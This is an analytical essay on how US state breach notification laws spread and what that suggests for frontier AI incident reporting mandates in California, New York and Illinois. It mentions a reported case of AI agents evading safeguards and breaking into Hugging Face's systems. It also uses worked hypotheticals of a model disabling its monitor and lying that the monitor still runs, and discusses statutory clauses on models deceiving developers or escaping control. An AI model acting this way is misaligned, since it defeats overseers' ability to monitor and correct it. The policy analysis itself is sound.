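# What the spread of state breach notification laws predicts for AI incident reporting mandates

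## Two kinds of reporting duty, and how laws spread between states

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell people when someone has gained access to personal data it held about them, and often to tell a state official as well. All fifty US states have one. An AI incident reporting duty requires an AI developer to report defined harmful or dangerous events to a public authority. Three states (California, New York and Illinois) now impose such a duty on frontier developers, the companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These duties are new, but breach notification laws go back more than twenty years, and their record may help predict how fast other states will adopt AI reporting duties, whether they will copy the first texts or improve on them, which early definitions will last, and how companies and Congress will respond.

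Breach notification laws and AI incident reporting mandates both require private companies to reveal failures that outsiders would otherwise struggle to discover. In both fields, state legislatures acted while Congress passed no general law. The Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) compared the two in September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had evaded the company's safeguards, got online and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. It reported that every state requires notice when a company exposes certain personal data, but that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if nobody's data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

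Simply extending breach laws would not fill that gap, because a statute requires a report only after a specific event, called the trigger. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that when a government borrows an existing reporting channel for AI, the channel "inherits the trigger it was built for". The trigger in breach laws is the exposure of personal data, such as Social Security numbers, so they would not require a report if a model deceived its developer without exposing any.

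Researchers have looked to safety-critical industries for advice on how AI incident reporting should work. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews nine of them, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and pesticides. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert advice that preceded California's statute, also draws on aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. These cases help with designing a reporting system, but they are less useful for understanding how fifty legislatures come to require one, because a federal agency set up the aviation system, while the states created breach notification requirements themselves, one statute at a time.

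A finished case also has a statistical advantage. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, warn against drawing general conclusions from policies that have only started to spread, and they have seen studies based on eight to twelve adoptions. Different factors influence the first and last states to adopt a policy, so an early estimate may describe only the early adopters. One study found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when the same two researchers updated the study with more adoptions. Three AI laws are far too few for this kind of analysis.

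Researchers mostly study policies that many states adopted, but plenty of policies stall. The Health Care Compact, through which states asked Congress to give them authority over health care, had four members when Karch and colleagues wrote about it in 2016. Relying on breach notification laws introduces the same selection bias, because every state adopted one. Their history can show how a reporting duty spreads when it does, but it is much weaker evidence that the next one will spread.

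### One ordinary case of each

Suppose an intruder copies a payroll company's file of names and Social Security numbers for its clients' employees. The company's lawyers first ask whether the file contains personal information as the law defines it. It does, because a name combined with a Social Security number fits the common definition that Stevens (2012) found across the states in *Data Security Breach Notification Laws*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service. Next they ask whether the file was encrypted, since breach laws generally exempt encrypted data, though the exemption may not apply if the intruder also took the key. If the file wasn't encrypted, some states may still not require notice when an investigation shows that harm is unlikely, while others require it based on the theft alone.

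If the duty applies, the company must write to each person in the file so that they can watch their accounts or freeze their credit. Depending on the state, it may also have to tell the attorney general and, after a large breach, the consumer reporting agencies that compile credit histories. The law that applies depends on where each person lives, so if the file covers employees from twelve states, the company's lawyers have to check twelve statutes.

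In the AI case, it can be unclear whether an event is reportable. Suppose engineers at a frontier developer use one of its models to maintain internal software, and they find that the model switched off a program that monitored its actions and then reported that the program was still running. Nobody was harmed and no customer noticed. The company has to decide whether this was a critical safety incident, which the three state laws require developers to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes this sort of deception if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company is the first to judge whether the disabled monitor meets that description.

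If the event qualifies, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a short report giving the date, why it qualifies, what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts these reports confidentially from developers and the public. Officials review the developer's report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but nobody outside government receives a letter.

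### The parts of a reporting duty

Both cases involved the same seven questions: whom the law covers, what triggers the duty, whom the company must tell, by when, what the law exempts, whether reports become public, and who enforces the law. Specialists break down the statutes in much the same way. Stevens lists seven standard elements of a breach law. *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey by the consumer organisation Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, covers fifty questions about each state's statute, under headings such as covered entities, timing and enforcement.

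| Part | Breach notification law | AI incident reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Most organisations that hold residents' personal data | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | An outsider acquires listed kinds of data; in some states, only if harm is likely | A critical safety incident |
| Whom the company must tell | The people concerned; in many states also an official | A state office |
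| By when | A number of days, or a phrase such as "without unreasonable delay" | A number of days, or sooner if lives are at risk |
| Exemptions | Encrypted data; often firms under federal banking or health rules | In California, deception that a test was designed to elicit |
| Publicity | The letters reach the public directly; some states also post reports online | In California, reports fall outside the public records law |
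| Enforcement | Usually the attorney general; in some states individuals can sue | In California, the attorney general |

Two of these rows use terms that need defining. The first often includes a threshold, a number of people, dollars or computing operations below which a duty does not apply. The exemptions in many statutes include a deemed compliance clause, which treats a firm that meets another regime's reporting rule as having met the statute's own. For example, a bank that follows federal guidelines on security incidents may have no further duty under state law.

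The trigger for reporting matters most because it decides which events get reported. Legislatures in both fields have had to choose whether to require reports of an event itself or only of its harm. For breach laws, the choice is whether the theft of data is enough or whether injury must also be likely. For AI laws, it is whether to cover near misses, events that could have caused a harm the law covers but did not. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that existing definitions differ. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, while California's definition also includes deceptive behaviour that only raises the risk of harm. A harm trigger produces fewer reports, misses early warnings, and leaves the company to judge how dangerous its own failure was.

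The choice of recipient depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim separate two goals, learning from accidents and holding companies to account, and argue that a single system rarely serves both, since people who expect a fine will not volunteer what went wrong. Breach letters also warn the people at risk, a purpose that scheme leaves out. The AI duties have no equivalent, so lessons from breach laws that depend on millions of people reading a letter will not carry over to confidential reports.

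### Four routes between governments

Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to others diffusion only when earlier adoptions affect later ones. Similar laws passed within a few years of each other do not count as diffusion if the states were only responding to the same problem.

Shipan and Volden (2008) give the standard account of how one government's choice affects another's in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*. They studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, and they distinguish four routes by which one city's choice can affect another's. When they write that "cities" learn or compete, they mean the mayors, managers and council members who make the decisions, and "states" here likewise means the officials who decide for them.

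Learning means adopting or changing a policy because of evidence about how it worked elsewhere. Their example is a child who sees someone touch a hot burner and keeps away from it. Emulation, which they call imitation, means adopting a policy because another government has it, without evidence of its effects, as when a child jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. The learner pays attention to the action and its consequences, while the emulator pays attention to who took it. A legislature learns when it rewrites its breach law after seeing how notices turned out in other states, and emulates when it enacts California's wording because it is California's.

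Economic competition between states can discourage or encourage the adoption of a law. A state that pays more generous welfare benefits than its neighbours may hold them down for fear of becoming a "welfare magnet" that draws poor people across the border. A state may also adopt a law when a common standard benefits everyone who shares it. Both effects are plausible for a reporting duty. Legislators might hold back for fear of driving companies away, or copy a neighbour's text to spare companies a second set of forms.

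The fourth route is coercion, in which a higher level of government requires a policy or penalizes refusal. American states raised their drinking ages under the threat of losing federal highway money. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) lists only the first three routes as the mechanisms that researchers typically distinguish. Coercion still belongs on the list for state reporting laws because Congress can override them.

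The routes are hard to tell apart in practice, because learning, emulation and competition can all make a government more likely to act once its neighbours have. Shipan and Volden measured each route separately. For learning, they used the share of a state's population living in cities that already had the rule, and for emulation, whether the nearest larger city had adopted it. They measured competition by the population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own. If a town is beside a city five times its size and neither has restaurant restrictions, the town scores 5.0 and the city 0.2. For coercion, they recorded whether the state had passed its own law and whether that law barred local action. They found evidence of all four routes. The effect of emulation faded quickly, and larger cities, which tend to have more professional governments, relied more on learning and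 less on emulation.

The weak point is the measure of learning, which captures the opportunity to learn. The two authors defend it by arguing that smoking restrictions did work, but they concede that where evidence of success is thin, it is difficult to say what anyone learned. That reservation applies fairly strongly to breach notification, because its effect on the harm it is meant to prevent is much harder to establish than the effect of a smoking ban.

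### Lock-in, patchwork and preemption

Lock-in occurs when an early definition or threshold persists because later laws and compliance systems build on it. Suppose the first state to act lists the kinds of data its law covers. Companies write procedures around the list, and the next legislature adopts it, partly because companies already know it. Changing the list then means changing several statutes and many company procedures, so it may stay even after thieves have moved on to other data. A definition can also last without lock-in because nobody has found a better one, and the two cases look the same from the outside.

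A patchwork is a set of state laws on one subject that differ in trigger, deadline, recipient or penalty. In Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015), the lawyer Phyllis Sumner listed differences among breach laws, including "what actually triggers the notification". Some covered paper documents, while others covered only electronic data. She also noted that many states defined personal information in similar terms, so a patchwork can still have a locked-in core. Businesses argue that the differences justify one national rule. Supporters of state laws answer, in the hearings that Stevens cites, that states can protect people more strongly.

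One national rule would normally mean preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Shipan and Volden treat preemption as the strongest form of coercion. In the cases they studied, states preempted cities, and the tobacco industry lobbied for state laws that would override stricter local ones. California's AI statute likewise bars cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Generally only Congress can preempt state laws, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that a December 2025 executive order did not change that for state AI laws.

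The prospect of preemption can speed up lawmaking. When North Carolina preempted local smoking rules, it left a three-month window in which localities could still pass their own and keep them. They passed 89 in those three months, compared with 16 in all the years before.

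## How breach notification reached all fifty states

### California, 2002

The California legislature passed the first breach notification law in 2002, and the law owed a good deal to chance. Joseph Simitian, who co-authored it, told the story in *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2009). In February 2002 he was a first-term member of the state Assembly, preparing a modest bill to make websites post a privacy policy and follow it. Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, he asked two privacy lawyers whether he should add anything. Deirdre Mulligan suggested a duty to tell people about security breaches, though she thought it a long shot. Chris Kelly expected heavy resistance but thought the clause could at least serve as a bargaining chip. Simitian had already rejected the idea as too ambitious, but he now added it. The Assembly passed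 the bill with 41 votes, the minimum needed in a house of 80.

On 5 April 2002, intruders broke into a database at the Teale Data Center, a state computing facility, and gained access to the names, Social Security numbers and payroll details of about 265,000 state workers. The state discovered the intrusion on 7 May and told its employees, including all 120 members of the legislature, by form letter on 21 May.

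Senator Steve Peace, who chaired the Senate's privacy committee, held a hearing in June and wanted a bill of his own. He and Simitian agreed to carry identical bills, one in each house. Peace's was Senate Bill 1386, the name most people use for the law. Because the bills also covered state agencies, Republicans who might have resisted a burden on business could vote for them as a rebuke to the bureaucracy. Business groups won an exemption for encrypted data and cheaper forms of notice for very large breaches, and their opposition faded. The Assembly approved Simitian's bill unanimously and without debate on 31 August. The governor signed SB 1386 on 25 September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003, according to the *Security Breach Notification Chart* (2008), the law firm Perkins Coie's guide to the state statutes.

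California's legislators had no other state's breach notification law to learn from. They acted because they had been victims themselves. Simitian also hoped that the law would prod other states or the federal government into action, but as far as the record shows, it had not done so by the end of 2004.

People outside California knew about the law. Skinner (2003), in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, debated whether it could serve as a template for national legislation. The legislative calendar explains part of the delay before other states followed. At the time, the legislatures of Arkansas, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas held regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so 2005 was their first regular session after California's law took effect. All five passed breach laws that year.

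### ChoicePoint

ChoicePoint, a data broker based near Atlanta, sold background information on consumers to employers, landlords, lenders and government agencies. Criminals posing as small businesses opened accounts and bought personal records. According to the company's timeline, reported in *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft* (Claims Journal, 2005), it detected possible fraud in October 2004 and went to the Los Angeles County sheriff. It claimed that the lead investigator told it in November to wait until January to tell consumers, to protect the investigation. It then sent letters to about 35,000 people, all in California.

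California was the only state whose law required the letters. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in his commentary *ChoicePoint* that the company at first said it would not notify anyone living elsewhere. Politicians in other states quickly demanded the same treatment for their residents. AccessWDUN, a Georgia news site, reported that a New York legislator asked his state to suspend an $800,000 ChoicePoint contract until the company agreed. Nineteen state attorneys general also wrote to the company. On 16 February 2005, ChoicePoint announced that it would write to another 110,000 people outside California, according to the Associated Press's *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005). The final count was about 163,000. The Washington State Attorney General later noted that the company had used California's law as its guide for the letters it sent nationwide.

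Other companies disclosed breaches within weeks. Joerling's law review note *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2010) lists disclosures between 25 February and 10 March by Bank of America (1.2 million records on a lost backup tape), the payroll firm PayMaxx, the shoe retailer DSW and the data company LexisNexis.

### Adoptions by year

The table dates each state by the first act that required notification. The adoption rate is the number of states that passed a law that year divided by the number that had none when the year began. In 2005, for example, 49 states had no law and 22 passed one, so the rate was 22 ÷ 49, or 45 percent.

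| Year | States without a law at the start | New adopters | Adoption rate | Which states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 50 | 1 | 2% | California |
| 2003 | 49 | 0 | 0% | |
| 2004 | 49 | 0 | 0% | |
| 2005 | 49 | 22 | 45% | Arkansas, Connecticut, Delaware, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, Louisiana, Maine, Minnesota, Montana, Nevada, New Jersey, New York, North Carolina, North Dakota, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Washington |
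| 2006 | 27 | 11 | 41% | Arizona, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Kansas, Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Utah, Vermont, Wisconsin |
| 2007 | 16 | 4 | 25% | Maryland, Massachusetts, Oregon, Wyoming |
| 2008 | 12 | 6 | 50% | Alaska, Iowa, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia |
| 2009 | 6 | 1 | 17% | Missouri |
| 2010 | 5 | 1 | 20% | Mississippi |
| 2011–2013 | 4 | 0 | 0% each year | |
| 2014 | 4 | 1 | 25% | Kentucky |
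| 2015–2016 | 3 | 0 | 0% each year | |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 33% | New Mexico |
| 2018 | 2 | 2 | 100% | Alabama, South Dakota |

Lists made at the time agree with these totals. Consumer Reports' *Notice of Security Breach State Laws*, dated 22 September 2005, lists 20 states besides California. *State Data Breach Laws Are Much Alike*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye, counts 21 by November. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which tracks state laws, gave Roll Call a total of 22 for the whole year. Joerling found that only Alabama, Kentucky, New Mexico and South Dakota had no law in April 2010. The total was 47 in NCSL's *Security Breach Notification Laws* (2016).

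Some entries depend on a judgement about what counts. Indiana's 2005 act covered only government agencies, and its law for businesses came a year later. Moving Indiana to 2006 would make the rate 43 percent in both years. Counting laws by the day they took effect also shifts the dates, because many legislatures gave companies some months to prepare. By the effective dates that Perkins Coie lists, ten laws took effect in 2005 and seventeen in 2006, so the peak came a year later for companies than for legislators.

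Breach notification laws spread with almost no slow start, unlike the S-shaped curve that diffusion studies often describe, which starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again. The number of states with a law stayed at one for more than two years, then reached 34 by the end of 2006 and 44 by the end of 2008. The last six states took ten more years. Yearly adoption rates are misleading near the end, because with four states left a single new law adds 25 percentage points, so pooling the years gives a steadier picture. Between 2005 and 2008, states without a law passed one at an average rate of 41 percent a year (43 adoptions over 104 state-years, counting one state-year for each state that entered a year without a law). Between 2009 and 2018, the rate was 16 percent (6 adoptions over 38 state-years).

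The early adoption rate would have been useless for forecasting. By the end of 2004 there had been one adoption in 148 state-years, or 0.7 percent a year. Applying that rate to the 49 remaining states would have predicted about 0.3 new laws in 2005, but 22 states adopted laws that year. This supports Mallinson and Jansa's warning about policies that have only started to spread. Forecasts based on the first few AI incident reporting laws could be too high or too low.

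### Did ChoicePoint cause the wave?

The usual account credits the ChoicePoint breach with the spread of state notification laws. Pam Greenberg of the NCSL told Roll Call that the breach spurred a number of the state laws, and Bingisser (2008), in *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting*, described them as following the breach.

The timing of the state laws is consistent with the ChoicePoint breach having prompted them, and so is the content of some. No state acted in the two years before the story broke, and Arkansas had a signed law 43 days after ChoicePoint's announcement of 16 February. *Security Breach Notification Laws* (Reddick, 2005), a brief for insurers, reports that 19 states had enacted laws by 1 July and seven more had bills pending. Consumer Reports describes Georgia's law as covering only data brokers and Maine's as covering only information brokers. ChoicePoint was that kind of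 company, and Georgia was its home state. In Alaska, the sponsors of a 2005 bill modelled on California's cited ChoicePoint and the 251 Alaskans in its files, and AkPIRG (2005), a consumer group, called the bill an appropriate response to the breach.

The rival explanation is that identity theft was already on legislators' agendas and the laws would have come anyway. Winn (2009) recounts in *Are "Better" Security Breach Notification Laws Possible?* that California's legislature had declared in SB 1386 that identity theft was one of the state's fastest-growing crimes. AccessWDUN reported that by the week of the ChoicePoint story, Senator Dianne Feinstein of California had already proposed a national version of the law and was calling for hearings on it. Five of the states that adopted laws in 2005 also had no regular legislative session in 2004 in which to pass one.

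Years of growing concern can explain why so many states were ready to act, but not why none did in 2004, when most legislatures were in session. Even excluding those five biennial states, 17 of the remaining 44 passed a law in 2005. Something early that year prompted them to act, but the Bank of America and LexisNexis disclosures followed ChoicePoint's so closely that their effects cannot be separated by date. Reddick credits "high profile security breaches" in the plural.

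States whose attorneys general wrote to ChoicePoint in protest were barely more likely than others to pass a notification law soon afterward. The Arizona Attorney General's announcement, misdated 2004, named all 19 signatories. Nine of their states (47 percent) passed a law in 2005, as did 13 of the 30 other states that did not yet have one (43 percent). By the end of 2006, the shares had risen to 68 and 67 percent. This suggests that alarm about a breach was not enough by itself to make states act, but the test is rough, since attorneys general do not pass laws and signing may be a poor measure of alarm in a legislature.

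Larger breaches did not bring faster adoption, either. In January 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed a breach that Joerling puts at 94 million consumers, more than 500 times ChoicePoint's total, yet the adoption rate fell that year from 41 to 25 percent. The most willing states had already acted, which may account for some of the drop. Still, the scale of the harm seems to have mattered less than the unequal treatment that the ChoicePoint breach exposed, since New Yorkers whose files the same thieves had bought did not get the letter that Californians did. Other states had an obvious remedy in California's law, whose text they could copy.

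Most plausibly, rising concern about identity theft made the laws likely, and the ChoicePoint breach determined their timing. The dates sponsors introduced their bills would help settle this, because a bill filed before 16 February 2005 could not have been a response to the breach.

Schneier believes the ChoicePoint story would never have become public without SB 1386. California's law exposed the scandal that persuaded other states to copy it, so this was diffusion in the strict sense. An AI incident reporting duty is less likely to spread this way because developers' reports to California are confidential. Officials could learn of a serious incident without any voter or legislator in another state hearing of it. A similar AI scandal is more likely to become public through a leak, a lawsuit, a victim or a company's own announcement than through the required reports.

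### Early and late adopters

Party control did little to distinguish early adopters from late ones. In 2005, six of the 22 adopters had a Republican governor and legislature, six had a Democratic governor and legislature, and ten had divided government. *Red, blue & purple data breach laws*, a study of party control when each state first passed its law, reports that states with divided control dominated, contrary to its hypothesis that one party would. Every state eventually passed a law, so the study's tally mostly reflects how common divided government was in those years and cannot show that divided states acted sooner. Still, the tally makes it hard to see breach notification as either party's project. Among the last six adopters, Missouri, Mississippi, Kentucky and New Mexico had divided governments, and Alabama and South Dakota were under Republican control.

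Population mattered more, though only loosely, with larger states tending to act earlier. Nine of the ten most populous states in the 2000 census had a law by the end of 2005, and Michigan followed in 2006. None of the last six states to pass a law was among the fifteen most populous. But four small states, North Dakota, Delaware, Montana and Rhode Island, also passed laws in 2005.

Region helps explain the timing of adoption only in the Northeast, where every state had a law by the end of 2007. In the South, eight of the sixteen states passed laws in 2005, but Mississippi, Kentucky and Alabama were among the last six states in the country to do so. States did not always follow their neighbours quickly. Alabama borders Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, which all had laws in 2005. North and South Dakota, which have small populations and similar politics, passed their laws thirteen years apart.

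The late states were aware of the problem. South Dakota's attorney general signed the 2005 letter to ChoicePoint. In 2007, 43 states and the District of Columbia settled with the company over the breach, and the Washington State Attorney General's published list includes all six of the last adopters. Alabama and South Dakota helped penalise the company for poor data security more than a decade before they required anyone to report a breach.

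Alaska's bill shows how a state could stall. The 2005 version had sponsors from both parties and backing from consumer advocates and AARP, the lobby for older Americans. In a letter in the AkPIRG file, the Information Technology Association of America, which represented more than 400 companies, praised the bill's aims but asked the committee to limit notices to breaches likely to do harm, make it easier to notify people by email, and remove individuals' right to sue. Alaska did not enact a law until 2008. The file doesn't prove that those objections caused the delay, but it does show that a vivid scandal, a ready-made text and bipartisan sponsors were not enough to pass a bill quickly.

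The last states to act most likely waited because other states' laws had made their own much less urgent. Simitian had expected that a company with a national database would find it awkward to notify only its Californian customers, and by 2009 he thought the spillover into other states had been greater than he had hoped. By 2010 a company with customers across the country had to notify people in 46 states, and leaving out Alabamians would have saved little and looked bad. Other states' laws mostly missed local businesses, such as an Alabama company that held only Alabamians' records. No single scandal seems to have pushed the last few states to act. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of adoption, and the states' legislators are not on record as giving it.

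In 2018, Alabama and South Dakota became the last states to pass breach notification laws (*On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, 2023). Their laws differed from California's 2002 text. According to the lawyers Caleb Skeath and Brooke Kahn, in a review that the blogger Dissent excerpted in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* (2019), both included broader definitions of personal information, fixed deadlines and notice to state regulators, which other states had been adding to their older laws by amendment.

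Spillover could slow the spread of AI incident reporting laws at a much earlier stage. A breach at an Alabama clinic might affect only Alabamians, so Alabama still had something to gain from its own law after 48 other states had acted. A dangerous failure in a frontier model is the same event in every state, so the next state to pass a reporting law would mostly receive copies of reports California already has. It might still want its own copies or tougher terms, but it would have less to gain than the states that followed California with breach laws in 2005.

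## The AI incident reporting laws passed so far

By early December 2026, three states had passed AI incident reporting laws, all of which defined the reportable event in almost identical words. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and signed a rewritten version in March 2026. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so until then only California's law requires developers to report.

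The adoption rate for AI incident reporting laws, measured the same way as for breach notification laws, was 4 percent in 2025 (two of 50 states) and 2 percent in 2026 (one of the remaining 48). That is slow, but breach notification laws started more slowly. Fourteen months after California enacted its breach law, no other state had followed.

### The three laws compared

The table is based on the text of the statutes. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces California's as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's is the State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act, and Illinois's is the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois penalties come from the engrossed text, an earlier version of the act that the General Assembly also publishes.

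| Part of the duty | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Incident: model weights | Unauthorised access, modification or copying that results in death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
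| Incident: catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Same | Same |
| Incident: loss of control | Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
| Incident: deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
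| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and the attorney general |
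| Public access to reports | Exempt from the public records law | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

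Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would break the law by concealing an incident, but the attorney general could not fine it under any of the three acts. The reporting requirement also covers only incidents involving frontier models. If one of the company's smaller models hurt someone, California and Illinois would encourage a report, but none of the laws would require one.

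New York exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such geographic limit (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require somebody to have been harmed. Most surprisingly, the theft of model weights has to be reported only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Some states' breach notification laws, by contrast, require notice of a data theft even if no harm results.

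The weights clause might have been broader. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed unauthorised access to model weights as a reporting trigger in both the California and New York bills. SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" more broadly in its whistleblower chapter, which protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents. That definition includes weight theft that damages only property, and the chapter covers foundation models of any size. An employee could therefore be responsible for incidents that the company has no duty to report. The mismatch may be left over from an earlier draft.

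The catastrophe clause depends on a separate definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
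- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude risks from information already public in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. They also do not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

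The harm threshold for loss of control is a single injury, rather than 50 victims. But none of the statutes defines "loss of control", so a developer has to decide whether a model that injured someone by following a badly written instruction was out of control or just made a mistake.

Only the deception clause covers near misses. It does not require any harm, but a developer could dispute each of its conditions. The model must have deceived its developer, so misleading a customer doesn't qualify. The deception must have been aimed at controls or monitoring, so a model that openly switched off a safeguard might fall outside the clause. Deception in a test is exempt only if the test was designed to elicit it, so a model that unexpectedly tampered with its monitor during a routine coding evaluation would still be covered. The episode must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe,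 which is the hardest condition to judge.

### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a frontier developer find logs showing that a model disabled a monitoring program and then reported that it was still running. The logs are enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The company investigates, and at 10 a.m. on Monday 8 March its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition.

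| State | If the clock starts on 1 March | If the clock starts on 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 10 a.m., Thursday 4 March | Not allowed |
| New York | 10 a.m., Thursday 4 March | 10 a.m., Thursday 11 March |
| California | Tuesday 16 March | Tuesday 23 March |

In Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a week of investigation after that doesn't extend the deadline. In New York, it starts at a determination or a reasonable belief, and the law doesn't state which applies if they fall at different times. The earlier one is the safer reading, because the words about reasonable belief would have no effect if a developer could always wait for its own determination.

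California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, but SB 53 does not define "discovering". California's deadline falls 12 days after Illinois's on the strictest reading and 19 days after it on the loosest. The looser reading would be hard to defend after 2026, because a developer that had told Illinois on 4 March that it reasonably believed an incident had occurred could hardly tell California that it discovered the incident on 8 March.

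A report due in 72 hours will probably contain less than one due in 15 days. All three laws let the developer file an amended report when it learns more, but none requires it to. A developer could meet its New York and Illinois deadlines with a few sentences and never add to them. The amended RAISE Act lets New York's office consider further requirements for information after an incident, which could close that gap.

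If the logs in this example also showed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for instance because the model was interfering with a hospital's systems, the developer would have until 10 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March to alert an appropriate authority. That could be the police rather than the state office that normally receives reports. California and New York make their ordinary deadlines "subject to" this 24-hour rule. It is unclear whether calling the police also satisfies the duty to report to the state office, so a cautious developer would contact both.

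Had the engineers found the same logs on 1 December 2026, the developer would have owed one report, to California, by 16 December.

### How New York's bill became California's law

The RAISE Act that the New York State Senate passed on 12 June 2025, a date given in Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, a statement from the bill's sponsor, was a different law from the one that will take effect. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to report a "safety incident", which meant either a known case of critical harm or one of four warning signs:

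- a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorised access to or escape of the model's weights;
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Under the June text, a warning sign counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The whole definition covered near misses, so nobody had to be hurt, whereas only one of the four clauses in the definition now in force in California covers them. An intrusion such as the one at Hugging Face, where AI agents acted on their own, would fit the June text more easily than California's deception clause.

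Hochul did not want that version. City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a proposal "nearly verbatim" to SB 53, and that legislators won a handful of changes to strengthen it. In New York, a governor can sign a bill after the legislature's leaders agree to pass revisions, called chapter amendments, in the next session. Hochul signed the June bill in December on those terms. The revisions became S. 8828, and MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on 27 March 2026 that she had signed it. S. 8828 repealed the article the June bill had created, replaced it with a new one, and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

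| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | All frontier developers |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million; also models distilled from these at a cost above $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Event | Critical harm, or a warning sign that shows increased risk | California's critical safety incident |
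| Size of the catastrophe | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Exemption from public records law | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
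| Release of dangerous models | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |

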